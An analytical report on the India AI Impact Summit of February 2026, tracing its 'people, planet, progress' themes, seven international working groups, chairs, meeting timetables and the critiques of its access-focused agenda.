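# The AI Impact Summit 2026 agenda: three themes, seven working groups and a research symposium

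## The summit and the series it belonged to

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of intergovernmental summits on artificial intelligence (AI), after Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025). The summits bring heads of government and ministers together with the chief executives of large AI companies, and governments issue joint statements that are not legally binding. The host largely chooses the subject. The United Kingdom focused on the danger from the most capable AI systems in 2023, while India focused on what AI could contribute to economic and social development and which countries would have the means to build it.

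The summits have grown much larger since the first one. The British organizers capped their meeting at 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives the Indian government's count of about 600,000 people attending in person in New Delhi, and delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organizations. The two attendance figures aren't directly comparable, because the Indian count covers the dates of a large public exhibition and almost certainly includes its visitors.

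### Organizers and dates

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was responsible for the summit, together with the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme it oversees. The mission supports shared computing power, datasets, Indian-built models, training and startups. *India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), a backgrounder from the government's press office, lists the same items among the core themes that the mission gave the summit. The international agenda thus came from the office that runs the domestic programme, which partly explains why the two look so alike. Software Technology Parks of India, another public body, managed the exhibition. Most events took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, and others at two more halls in the city.

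On December 3, 2025, the junior minister Jitin Prasada said in a reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the summit should produce "actionable recommendations" for the long term rather than immediate binding rules (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

The summit's dates changed, and official Indian sources still disagree about them. IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note*, an early outline of the agenda, describes a two-day meeting on February 19 and 20. By January 2026 the organizers had a five-day programme, February 16 to 20. They scheduled the opening ceremony, the leaders' plenary and a roundtable of chief executives for the 19th, and put most of the new events before it: an exhibition (the India AI Impact Expo) from the 16th, a set of casebooks on the 17th and a research symposium on the 18th. During the event, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, announced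 that the Expo would stay open until the 21st and would close to the general public on the 19th, according to News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21 following overwhelming response* (2026).

That extra day accounts for most of the confusion. The summit closed on February 20. Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026) includes a government release of that date, which describes a five-day event that "concluded today". The government later gave the dates as February 16–21, evidently counting the Expo. NeGD's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a notice from the ministry's e-governance division, gives the dates as February 18–19, which fits only the days around the leaders' meeting. In the declaration, which the Indian embassy in Serbia posted as *AI Impact Summit Declaration,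 New Delhi* (2026), participants date their gathering to February 19 alone.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The United Kingdom convened the first summit on November 1–2, 2023, to agree next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether from deliberate misuse or from systems that do not do what people intend, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in proportion to them. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the declaration, among them the United States, China and India, and New Zealand followed in October 2024. Development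 received only a brief mention, in a passage welcoming policies that would help developing countries build up their own AI capacity.

South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly chaired the second summit, on May 21–22, 2024, and widened the subject to three goals: safety, innovation and inclusivity. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the signatories of the summit's two political statements. Leaders of ten wealthy countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, without India. Ministers from 27 countries, including India, and the EU agreed a longer statement and undertook to work out when a model's risks would count as severe, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. China sent a delegation but signed neither text. Sixteen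 companies also signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, notes that nobody can punish a company for breaking them. The ministers' statement also had a clause on easier access to AI resources for startups, small firms and universities, a subject to which India later gave its own working group.

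France held the third summit on February 10–11, 2025, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chairing alongside President Emmanuel Macron, and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". Inclusion and sustainability now led the agenda. The joint statement, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, prioritized wider access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international coordination. In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits and promised further work on disinformation and transparency. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (CSIS counted 61 signatories). The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement offered too little "practical clarity"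 on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Washington gave no official explanation, but CSIS reported American irritation at the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted Vice President JD Vance telling delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

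The Paris summit had more signatories than any before it, but CSIS judged that it produced comparatively few concrete measures, and the country that founded the series declined to sign. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and working through the United Nations and other existing bodies instead. A week before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, had credited the series with real achievements, including the company commitments and an international scientific report on AI safety. But after examining how hosts, participants and the agenda were chosen, they called the series an "improvised sequence" and urged governments to give it a more formal structure. The lack of one left India, the next host, largely free to rewrite the agenda.

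### Why India wanted to host

Modi announced the New Delhi summit while in Paris, according to *India–AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on the government information portal Vikaspedia. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) connect the summit to India's 2023 presidency of the G20 group of large economies in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a critical essay published a month before the event. The presidency strengthened India's claim to be a bridge between rich countries and the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. In AI, they write, India presents itself as a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches, with technology that serves the public instead of corporations or the state.

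The summits also brought promises of investment over several years. France secured pledges of more than €109 billion at its summit. After New Delhi, the Indian government expected over $200 billion in AI-related investment, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026).

The model for the third way is digital public infrastructure, meaning shared national digital systems on which public offices and private firms build their own services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, an identity scheme, and UPI, a payments system. The Morung Express' *India’s AI summit to focus on people, planet, progress* covered a January 2026 discussion in the US Capitol, where Namgya Khampa, India's deputy chief of mission in Washington, argued that these systems had widened access to public services and finance for more than 1.4 billion Indians at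 low cost. Khampa also argued that AI would be a "force multiplier" on top of them.

Deshmukh and colleagues dispute the record. They write that automated decisions about welfare have locked people out of benefits with little accountability, and that Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate India's payments system even though its protocol is open. The payments example matters most for the summit because much of its agenda concerned open and shared resources. The Indian state promoted an open payments system, but two foreign-owned apps took most of the business. Openness alone seems unlikely to do better in AI, where India depends on large technology companies for the infrastructure as well.

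Having a host from the Global South changed the agenda mainly in the problem the organizers started from. At Bletchley Park, governments had asked how to keep the most powerful systems under control. IndiaAI began its background note by asking who has such systems at all, and described a widening "Global AI Divide" in which a few countries and companies hold most AI resources, meaning the computing power, datasets, trained models and skilled people that developers need to build AI. Computing power, usually shortened to compute, refers to the specialized chips and data centers on which developers train and run their models. India's own shared pool had more than 38,000 graphics processors by February 2026, according to Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Safety stayed on the agenda, but the organizers treated much of it as a question of access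 too, because they worried that only rich countries would have the tools to test a model before its release.

Supporters saw this as a correction. At the Capitol event, a speaker from ORF America, a think tank, said abstract or existential risks had dominated much of the early debate, while developing countries wanted to know whether AI would improve their clinics and schools. Khampa added that India meant to broaden participation in AI governance, not lower its standards.

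The background note described the New Delhi summit as the first "of this series" in the Global South. By January the Press Information Bureau had dropped that qualifier and was calling it the first global AI summit in the Global South. The narrower claim is safer, because the governments that signed in Paris had already named a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, among the next milestones for AI.

Deshmukh and colleagues' larger objection is that the Global South is not one bloc with one interest. Rwanda and Nigeria compete with India for the same investors, and India exports its own software platforms to other developing countries. In their account, governments across the Global South are advertising their populations to AI companies as a route to scale. Wider access could then mean little more than new customers for the same few suppliers. They still see potential in the part of the agenda on access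 to AI resources. Their test is whether governments pay for locally built alternatives or only help the dominant products work in more languages.

### How the agenda fitted together

The organizers arranged the agenda in layers. Three themes, people, planet and progress (the organizers' word was "sutras", Sanskrit for guiding principles or threads), supplied the principles. Seven international working groups, which the organizers called "chakras", each took one subject:

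- human capital, meaning skills and jobs
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, which covered AI's use of energy and other resources
- science
- democratizing AI resources
- AI for economic growth and social good

The summit also included public events alongside the working groups, and it ended with a joint statement, the New Delhi Declaration. On February 21, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported its adoption. The table follows the government's programme as of January 21, with the Expo's extra day added.

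| Date | Event | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025–January 2026 | Eight regional conferences with Indian state governments | Gathering local uses of AI and policy suggestions |
| February 16–21 | India AI Impact Expo | Showing AI products to investors, officials and the public |
| February 17 | Release of casebooks | Documenting uses of AI in health, energy, education, agriculture, gender empowerment and accessibility |
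| February 17–18 | AI by HER, one of three prize competitions | Promoting AI projects led by women |
| February 18 | Research symposium | Presenting research on AI and its impact, with a showcase for work from the Global South |
| February 19 | Opening ceremony, leaders' plenary, chief executives' roundtable | The leaders' meeting |
| February 20 | Council of the Global Partnership on AI | A meeting of a separate intergovernmental forum to which India belongs |

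## The three themes: people, planet and progress

The themes began as a phrase Prime Minister Modi used at an outreach session of the G7 summit in Canada in June 2025. He spoke of "India's call for People, Planet, and Progress" and invited the other leaders to New Delhi, according to the text on PMIndia, the prime minister's website. He presented the phrase as an English equivalent of a domestic political slogan that promises development for all, with everyone's support, trust and effort. Governments had already used "people and the planet" in the title of their joint statement in Paris.

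The government was still asking the public to suggest themes when Modi posted highlights of the speech on June 18. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), on a state website for citizens' suggestions, invited ideas on "the themes, focus areas, and key deliverables" from June 6 to June 30. Later that month, Abhishek Agarwal, speaking for India at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Norway, credited the three words to the prime minister and said the summit would focus on all of them, according to the transcript of IGF's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact The Role of International Cooperation* (2025). MeitY held five rounds of public consultation on the framework, The NFA Post reported. Outsiders may therefore have influenced what each theme covered, but they apparently did not influence the choice of themes.

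### Three versions of the definitions

In its 2025 background note, IndiaAI based the people theme on the idea that AI must serve humanity "in all its diversity" and leave nobody behind. The theme had three aims: human development in a society that uses AI, inclusion, and "robust frameworks" for safe and trusted AI. IndiaAI used "inclusion" to mean systems that work in many languages, treat women and men fairly, suit people with disabilities and fit the culture of their users. The third aim, safety, had been the whole subject of the 2023 summit.

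For the planet theme, IndiaAI described a "dual imperative" to build AI that consumes fewer resources and to use AI to cope with climate change, protect the environment and make scientific discoveries. Science is an odd fit under an environmental heading. IndiaAI justified including it by saying that AI is changing how people understand and influence "the biological systems that sustain humanity", a reason that fits ecology or genetics better than physics.

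The progress theme concerned the distribution of AI's benefits. IndiaAI wanted to open up access to datasets, computing infrastructure and advanced models, and to apply AI in healthcare, education, government and farming. It expected this to bring higher productivity and inclusive growth.

Two shorter versions came later. IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, an undated page on the official website, uses the working groups' longer, final names, so it is evidently more recent than the note. The government's press office then cut each theme to a single sentence in its backgrounder of February 8, 2026, eight days before the summit opened.

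| Theme | Background note, 2025 | Summit website, undated | Backgrounder, February 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human development; inclusion across languages, gender, disability and culture; safe and trusted AI | Cultural diversity, dignity and inclusion; safety, trust and shared benefit | Rights, access to services, trust and equitable benefits |
| Planet | Resource-efficient AI; AI for climate resilience, environmental protection and scientific discovery | A smaller resource footprint; AI for climate resilience and environmental protection | Energy efficiency and responsible use of resources; AI for climate action and environmental resilience |
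| Progress | Shared access to datasets, computing and models; AI in health, education, government and farming; productivity and growth | Shared access to key AI resources; AI in the same four sectors; inclusive growth | Innovation, capacity building, productivity, growth and development |

IndiaAI dropped scientific discovery first, leaving it out of the website's definition of planet. Shared access to AI resources remained until February, when the Press Information Bureau left it out of its definition of progress. The bureau also kept "trust" in the people theme but dropped "safe", and it added a promise to safeguard rights without naming any right or a way to enforce one.

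Some of this is ordinary shortening. A press officer with one sentence per theme has to leave things out, and the same backgrounder still lists science and the sharing of AI resources among the seven working groups, so both were still on the agenda. But shortening can't explain the new reference to rights. It also can't explain why the press office kept productivity and growth under progress but cut unequal access to AI resources, which IndiaAI had presented as the reason for holding this kind of summit.

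Officials used the themes even more loosely in their examples. In a backgrounder of January 20, the Press Information Bureau illustrated people with telemedicine, personalized teaching and financial fraud detection, and planet with crop prediction, precision farming and drones that monitor fields. Its examples of progress included food delivery and the translation of court judgments. This moved health and education from progress to people, and farming from progress to planet. Ten days later, at an event at CSIS, India's ambassador in Washington, Vinay Kwatra, gave planet a different meaning. *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on “People, Planet, and Progress”* (Jayaraman, 2026) reports that he explained it as technology that is "not centered just on a particular geography" and is available to the whole planet. This meaning concerns access rather than energy or the climate, although India's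 principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, raised AI's electricity use at the same event.

Because these headings can be interpreted so broadly, a hundred governments can easily agree to them, but it is also hard to tell what would count as failing to meet one. The organizers did not set a target in any of the three versions.

### From themes to working groups

IndiaAI wrote that the seven working groups would "translate" the themes into concrete areas of action. It published no table assigning each group to a theme, either in the note or on the website, and the press office listed the groups unsorted in both of its backgrounders. The grouping is therefore an inference, but the wording of the note supports it well. The three aims under people are the subjects of the first three groups on IndiaAI's list, and the remaining four groups follow the definitions of planet and progress in order:

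- People: human capital; inclusion for social empowerment; safe and trusted AI
- Planet: resilience, innovation and efficiency; science
- Progress: democratizing AI resources; AI for economic growth and social good

IndiaAI wanted every working group to produce benefits in line with all three themes, so the boundaries between themes weren't meant to be strict. Its case for the group on AI resources cited people, planet and progress in one sentence. Its case for the group on energy was partly about fairness, because countries with weak infrastructure struggle to run AI that needs a lot of power.

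*For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), sorts the groups differently. It puts human capital and inclusion under people, resilience under planet, and AI resources under progress, along with a platform for sharing successful uses of AI. It doesn't assign a theme to the science group or the safe and trusted AI group, and doesn't explain why. But the omissions match the words missing from the February definitions. Without "scientific discovery" in planet and "safe" in people, neither group clearly fits a theme.

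The organizers also renamed the "Social good" group, which IndiaAI had subtitled "AI to Advance Development Goals", to "AI for economic growth and social good". The new name anticipated the later definition of progress.

The summit's declaration gave the working groups far more prominence than the themes. Kwatra had said in January that India wanted a comprehensive declaration reflecting people, planet and progress. In the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, the participants devoted a section to each group's subject and called the seven subjects "pillars", a word the organizers had earlier used for the themes. They referred to the three themes only in the last sentence, without naming them. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, Modi used a new label for India's approach, the "MANAV" (human) vision, which he described as based on inclusivity, security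 and the public good, according to PMIndia.

### India's case in Washington

Namgya Khampa of the Indian embassy gave one of the fuller official explanations of the themes at the January discussion of American and Indian cooperation on AI, held in the US Capitol. *U.S.-India Strategic Cooperation on AI*, by the think tank ORF America, dates the event to January 15, 2026, and lists the organizers as ORF America, the embassy and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. *Think Tanks Convene Discussion in US Ahead of February's AI Summit* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI published in LatestLY, also lists the Senate AI Caucus as a host and puts the event on a Friday, which would be January 16.

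The host's date is more likely to be correct. New Kerala's *India's AI Summit to Shift Global Talks from Principles to Practical Outcomes* (2026) is a report from another agency, IANS, time-stamped 8:15 on January 16. If that is Indian time, it was still Thursday evening in Washington. ORF America posted a summary of the discussion instead of a transcript, so Khampa's wording comes from IANS.

Khampa summed up the three themes as "AI for all", a phrase India also uses in its national AI strategy. She said AI should empower individuals, not marginalize them. It should use resources efficiently and fit sustainability goals, and it should support fair economic growth, especially in healthcare, education, agriculture and public services. Her description was close to IndiaAI's original note. IANS doesn't report Khampa listing the seven working groups. ORF America mentions in its summary that seven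 groups were negotiating a summit statement, but doesn't attribute this to any speaker.

Her description of AI as a "force multiplier" was an argument about delivering public services. India's digital public infrastructure already reaches most of the population, so a government that adds AI to it doesn't need to build a new channel to each citizen. One existing example is Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that farmers use to ask about an income-support scheme in 11 regional languages. It handles more than 20,000 queries a day, according to the Press Information Bureau. But if the infrastructure wrongly shuts people out of welfare, as Deshmukh and colleagues say India's has, adding AI could multiply that exclusion too.

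Khampa had also promised wider participation without lower standards. Participation did widen, with the ministry listing 92 countries and organizations as endorsing the declaration. It is less clear whether standards were maintained. The declaration's measures are voluntary, and Singh and colleagues point out that it never uses the word "safety", an omission that has a history in the working group on safe and trusted AI. India got broad agreement on a text that commits its endorsers to little, but it didn't give up any enforceable rule, because earlier summit statements weren't binding either.

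Dhruva Jaishankar, ORF America's executive director, moderated the discussion and contrasted the early debate about existential risk with developing countries' more practical concerns. Jaishankar argued that, despite their regional differences, these countries shared poor access to technology, tight budgets and the danger that others would write the rules without them. Jaishankar then argued that helping them was in America's own interest, because if democracies didn't offer affordable and trustworthy AI, somebody else would.

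Some evidence supports this account of priorities. At the IGF session, Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, named infrastructure, skills and data as the main barriers to AI in Africa. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, told the same audience that about 75% of people in Europe and other developed countries feared for their jobs, while 70% in the Global South thought AI might help them. He didn't name the surveys, so the figures are only a rough indication. This is evidence about what governments and the public pay attention to. It doesn't show that a catastrophe caused by AI would be less likely to hurt poorer countries, and the Indian government itself had signed the warning at Bletchley Park.

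### Access and power

Khampa suggested a division of labour in which the United States supplied frontier research, capital and advanced applications, which companies could test in India and then scale up worldwide. Deshmukh and colleagues saw that arrangement as the problem. Their January 2026 essay, from a partnership between the research groups AI Now Institute in New York, Aapti Institute and The Maybe, said the themes "may be intentionally broad but can appear unfocused". They also thought the word "power" was missing, although they mistakenly listed the themes as "People, Power, and Planet".

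Deshmukh and colleagues base their argument on the difference between access and power. A country gains access when its researchers get more computing time and its citizens get a chatbot in their own language. Power lies with whoever owns the chips and models, sets the prices and keeps the profits. An Indian startup could have plenty of access and still depend entirely on a foreign supplier, and they ask whether such firms will be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies". They point to recent deals as a sign of where India is heading. OpenAI is expanding teachers' access to its tools, Anthropic is promoting its models in agriculture and education, and Google uses the country to test and fine-tune its models.

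Deshmukh and colleagues also complained that promoters of AI for development rarely say who bears the burden. Workers in the Global South label data and moderate content for AI companies, and data centers take land, energy and water from places that are short of them. They therefore expected the summit to present democratization, climate and development in a "defanged" form that left existing dependence in place.

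The organizers' documents only partly match the essay's forecast. IndiaAI had started from the same diagnosis, but it proposed wider access and nothing on ownership or competition. The February definition of progress leaves out sharing AI resources, which is closer to what the critics predicted.

The organizers' best answer came a month before the essay, in a speech by an Indian minister on December 16. In the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Hon'ble Minister of State's Speech on "From Action to Impact"* (2025), the minister said the summit would address unequal access to compute, data, talent and capital. Democratizing AI was "not just about access to tools", the minister argued, because countries also needed their own skills, datasets, computing resources and institutions. "Capacity cannot be imported; it must be built locally." Deshmukh and colleagues could agree with nearly all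 of that. But the minister proposed no way to reduce a foreign company's control over the models a country uses, which can persist even after years of training engineers and collecting datasets.

Singh and colleagues make the stronger case in India's favour, with the advantage of writing after the event. They argue that literacy, workers' transitions and linguistic inclusion gained institutional weight by becoming part of a summit's formal structure. In their view, the work on AI resources dealt directly with the inequalities that decide which countries produce AI and which only consume it. They also expect later hosts, starting with Switzerland in 2027, to find the new direction hard to reverse. Some essays in the same collection come close to the critics' position. One argues that better datasets won't achieve linguistic inclusion by themselves, because it depends on who produces and digitizes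 a language and who takes part in collecting the data. Another warns that India must attach environmental conditions to its data centers now, because adding them later will be harder.

The supporters have the stronger case on the agenda itself, because India did put development and access before heads of government. But the critics are right that nothing in the themes commits anyone to share control. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) credit India with a less Western-centric agenda, but also report complaints of corporate capture and of civil society groups being physically excluded from the event.

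### Comparison with the OECD principles

The organizers could also point to approval from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries whose AI principles are among the best-known international standards in the field. OECD staff wrote in *Turning AI ambition into action*, a blog post published before the summit, that the three themes "align closely" with those principles and with the work of the Global Partnership on AI. They didn't match any theme to a particular principle, and the post carries a disclaimer that the views are their own. The OECD also took part in the summit, with practical guidance to deliver for the human capital group and a meeting of the partnership's council in New Delhi.

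India's themes loosely match the OECD's AI principles, which OECD governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Five of the principles set out values for AI: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. India's themes overlap heavily with the growth and sustainability principle. The press office brought the people theme closer to the human rights principle when it added rights in February, and moved it further from the safety principle when it removed "safe". Transparency and accountability appear in none of the three sets of definitions, though the press office assigned both to the working group on safe and trusted AI. Most of the OECD's values are standards of conduct for the people who develop and operate AI systems, whereas India's themes describe the results AI should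 bring.

The OECD's bloggers interpreted the themes to fit their own interests, much as Indian officials had. They took progress to mean how governments buy, evaluate and oversee AI, which is the OECD's speciality but a small part of what IndiaAI meant. *People, Planet, Progress*, another post on the OECD's site, presented the planet theme as an opportunity for an international agreement on AI's effect on the climate, with AI included in existing climate frameworks and their environmental accounting. That would have given the planet theme something measurable, which the organizers' definitions lacked.

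## How the seven working groups were set up and run

The three themes had no targets or tasks, so the seven working groups had to supply anything concrete in the agenda. In mid-2025, the Indian government collected ideas from almost anyone who wanted to offer them. IndiaAI then defined seven subjects, and in November the government invited other governments and international organizations to start work on them.

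### Consultations at home and abroad

The online consultation of June 2025 was the most open part of the process. MyGov received 645 submissions and let anyone read them. One contributor proposed responsible AI, training for young people and support for startups, with a focus on healthcare, farming and education. A comment in Hindi asked the organizers to put the public interest first. A chatbot almost certainly wrote it, since it ended with an offer to adapt the text for education, health or jobs.

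The number of submissions is therefore weak evidence of their influence. Every subject on the first contributor's list reached the agenda in some form, but they are so familiar in Indian AI policy that the organizers would probably have chosen them anyway.

Carnegie India (2025) reported that the summit's organizers had engaged with more than 500 organizations and held dialogues in Paris, Cape Town, Berlin, Oslo and Tokyo. It called the summit's design "deeply consultative", but it was praising a process in which it took part, since its report covered an official pre-summit meeting it had organized with India's foreign ministry. The outreach abroad included a session at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, moderated by Henri Verdier of France. A host can learn a lot from such sessions, but they don't involve negotiation.

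Other organizations held their own events under the summit's name, and IndiaAI listed them on its website beside the working group they supposedly related to. The long list in IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* includes a workshop in Cape Town on combining AI with digital public infrastructure and a closed-door roundtable in London, where the Tony Blair Institute gathered about 20 people. Several organizers promised white papers for the summit. Some events had little connection to their working group. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* lists one in Delhi at which Google announced a $15 billion AI hub, and it is hard to see what advice the group could have taken from an investment announcement.

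### Names, chairs and partner countries

IndiaAI gave the groups short names in its first background note and had lengthened three of them by November 2025. It added economic growth to "Social good", and changed "Inclusion" to "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Resilience" to "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". The word "efficiency" made the last group's subject clearer, because by "resilience" IndiaAI had always meant AI that uses less energy, not protection from disasters.

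The social good group changed more. IndiaAI originally wanted it to find AI applications that serve the public interest and help other countries copy them. In its later one-line description, IndiaAI put productivity and innovation ahead of inclusive development. The organizers never quite settled on the group's new name, and the Press Information Bureau used both "economic development" and "economic growth" in a February 8 backgrounder.

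Each group had an Indian chair, who led it with partner countries. Three of the chairs were secretaries, the most senior civil servants in Indian ministries and departments. The government's press releases call them "chair", while IndiaAI's website lists an "India Co-Chair" beside a "Country Co-Chair", which suggests a more equal arrangement.

| Working group | Indian chair | Partner countries | In-person meeting |
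|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | T. G. Sitharam, professor | Philippines, Rwanda | Guwahati, January 5–6, 2026 |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal, chief secretary of the state of Maharashtra | Nigeria, Switzerland | Hyderabad, January 16, 2026 |
| Safe and trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, professor at IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Chennai, December 11, 2025 |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, power secretary | France, United Arab Emirates (unconfirmed) | Bengaluru, January 20, 2026 |
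| Science | Abhay Karandikar, science and technology secretary | Canada, Singapore | Mumbai, January 8, 2026 |
| Democratizing AI resources | Saurabh Garg, statistics secretary | Egypt, Kenya | Bhubaneswar, December 18, 2025 |
| AI for economic growth and social good | Debjani Ghosh, of the government think tank NITI Aayog | Indonesia, Netherlands | Lucknow, January 12, 2026 |

The pairs of countries come from the organizers' November 2025 overview, and other sources confirm many of them. IndiaAI's page for the economic group lists Indonesia and the Netherlands, and its *Science Working Group* page lists Canada and Singapore. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, names the same pair for science in *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IDRC, a Canadian research funder that supported Canada in the role, also names this pair.

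The exception is the United Arab Emirates. On its page for the resilience group, IndiaAI names only France. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, also described the group as co-chaired by France and India, according to a summary of her summit speech in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*. The UAE may have withdrawn or agreed to a role it never really took up. The November overview alone is weak evidence that the UAE helped run the group.

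Official messaging promised that the summit would "give voice to the Global South", a phrase that Deshmukh and colleagues examined in their AI Now Institute essay. The organizers largely kept this promise in their choice of who led the working groups. Seven of the fourteen partners in the overview are developing countries, and four of those are in Africa. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were not partners in any group.

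Developing and wealthy countries were spread unevenly across the groups. In the human capital and AI resources groups, both partners were developing countries, while the science and resilience groups had only wealthy ones. Egypt and Kenya, the partners in the AI resources group, could speak with authority about a shortage of compute, but the countries and companies with the most compute to share weren't leading the discussion, and the group couldn't make them share it.

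### A timetable that slipped into January

The organizers had planned at least three virtual meetings and one hybrid meeting for each group in November and December 2025. Only two groups held their hybrid meeting by the end of the year. The other five held theirs in January, and the last was the resilience group's in Bengaluru, for which IndiaAI had given tentative dates of January 16–20. That meeting took place on January 20, according to *From Scale to Resilience*, a notice from KIAC (a research centre at the host institute), and Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru*.

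That left 27 days before the summit opened. *NeGD's India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* reports that the groups deliberated for "several months" before the summit's third day, which began with a discussion of their results. The AI resources group first met on November 6, so it had about fifteen weeks, including the New Year holidays. That is little time for dozens of governments to agree on anything detailed, which helps explain why the groups mostly produced voluntary documents.

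The sources give different dates for the Chennai meeting. Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) announced a closed-door meeting of the safe and trusted AI group there for December 11, 2025, and the host university's research centre published an hour-by-hour programme for that day. Digital India's official calendar lists a meeting in the city on January 10, 2026, in *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai*, but the entry doesn't name a group or a venue, and its description is the same one used for every city. December 11 is therefore the date to use, and the January entry is probably left over from an earlier plan. The Hyderabad date is less certain than the others because it comes from the same calendar, in *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad*.

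The organizers first planned to hold the economic group's meeting in Kanpur, Uttar Pradesh, but IndiaAI later announced that it would take place in the state capital, Lucknow, on January 12. IndiaAI gave no reason for the change.

Government agencies and the press often described these meetings as Indian events, although the groups were international. The Press Information Bureau (2026) said the Guwahati meeting would inform "national-level deliberations and policy outcomes". The opening speakers it named were two officials from the state of Assam, the group's chair, the director of the local technology institute and an IndiaAI official. AI Spectrum India's *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026* also reported "national deliberations" in Hyderabad. Maharashtra's state government and IIT Bombay helped host the science group in Mumbai, according to the Press Information Bureau's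 *Conclave on AI for Science Sets the Agenda* (2026).

The Bhubaneswar meeting is the clearest case of a session that mixed international and domestic business. Egypt co-chaired it, The Mainstream (2025) reported, but it also opened a three-day regional conference, and participants discussed data infrastructure, computing power and skills under India's national programme. Odisha's technology minister, Mukesh Mahaling, said its main purpose was to align the state with the February event in New Delhi, according to Lokmat Times' *Odisha govt and India AI Mission host key meet*. This was useful for Indian states that wanted to take part, but much of the day must have been less relevant to any foreign delegates who had joined by video to discuss worldwide access to AI resources.

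### The meeting of November 6, step by step

The virtual meetings had a more international purpose, and the first one on AI resources shows how the secretariat organized them. The Indian embassy in Budapest published the invitation, the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting*. The government invited "government representatives and international organisations" but did not list companies, universities or civil society groups.

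Delegates had to register online by November 5. They could prepare their answers before the call because the circular came with an issue note, a short paper in which the secretariat set out the problem and asked three guiding questions. The questions covered affordable access, pooling infrastructure, and what richer economies, development institutions and technology companies could contribute.

The meeting ran for 90 minutes from 5:30 p.m. in New Delhi, which was mid-afternoon in Nairobi and 7 a.m. in Washington. The organizers used the first half hour for a welcome, an introduction to the summit, and a presentation of the group's priorities and deliverables, each lasting ten minutes. The delegates then had 55 minutes for open discussion, and the organizers closed with five minutes of remarks.

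According to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), a podcast interview with the group's chair, the group had more than 30 member countries and several international organizations. If 30 countries had each spoken once during the 55-minute call, they would have had less than two minutes apiece. Most of the detailed comments had to come in writing, and the secretariat set a deadline of November 13, one week after the call. A small delegation with a clear position could meet that deadline, but a government that needed to consult several ministries would have found it tight, even with the issue note beforehand.

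The sequence also gave the secretariat a good deal of control. It defined the problem and chose the questions before the members met, and it presented the deliverables before discussion began. Members could still object or propose alternatives, but in this first round they were commenting on India's framing of the subject and did not yet have a draft of a final document.

In the interview, Garg describes the method differently. He says the group worked from the bottom up, shaping its agenda through consultations, bilateral talks and outreach beyond official channels rather than starting from the positions of the leading AI countries. He says the recurring concerns were concentrated compute, poor access to good data, dependence on outside platforms, and the danger that much of the Global South would be left out.

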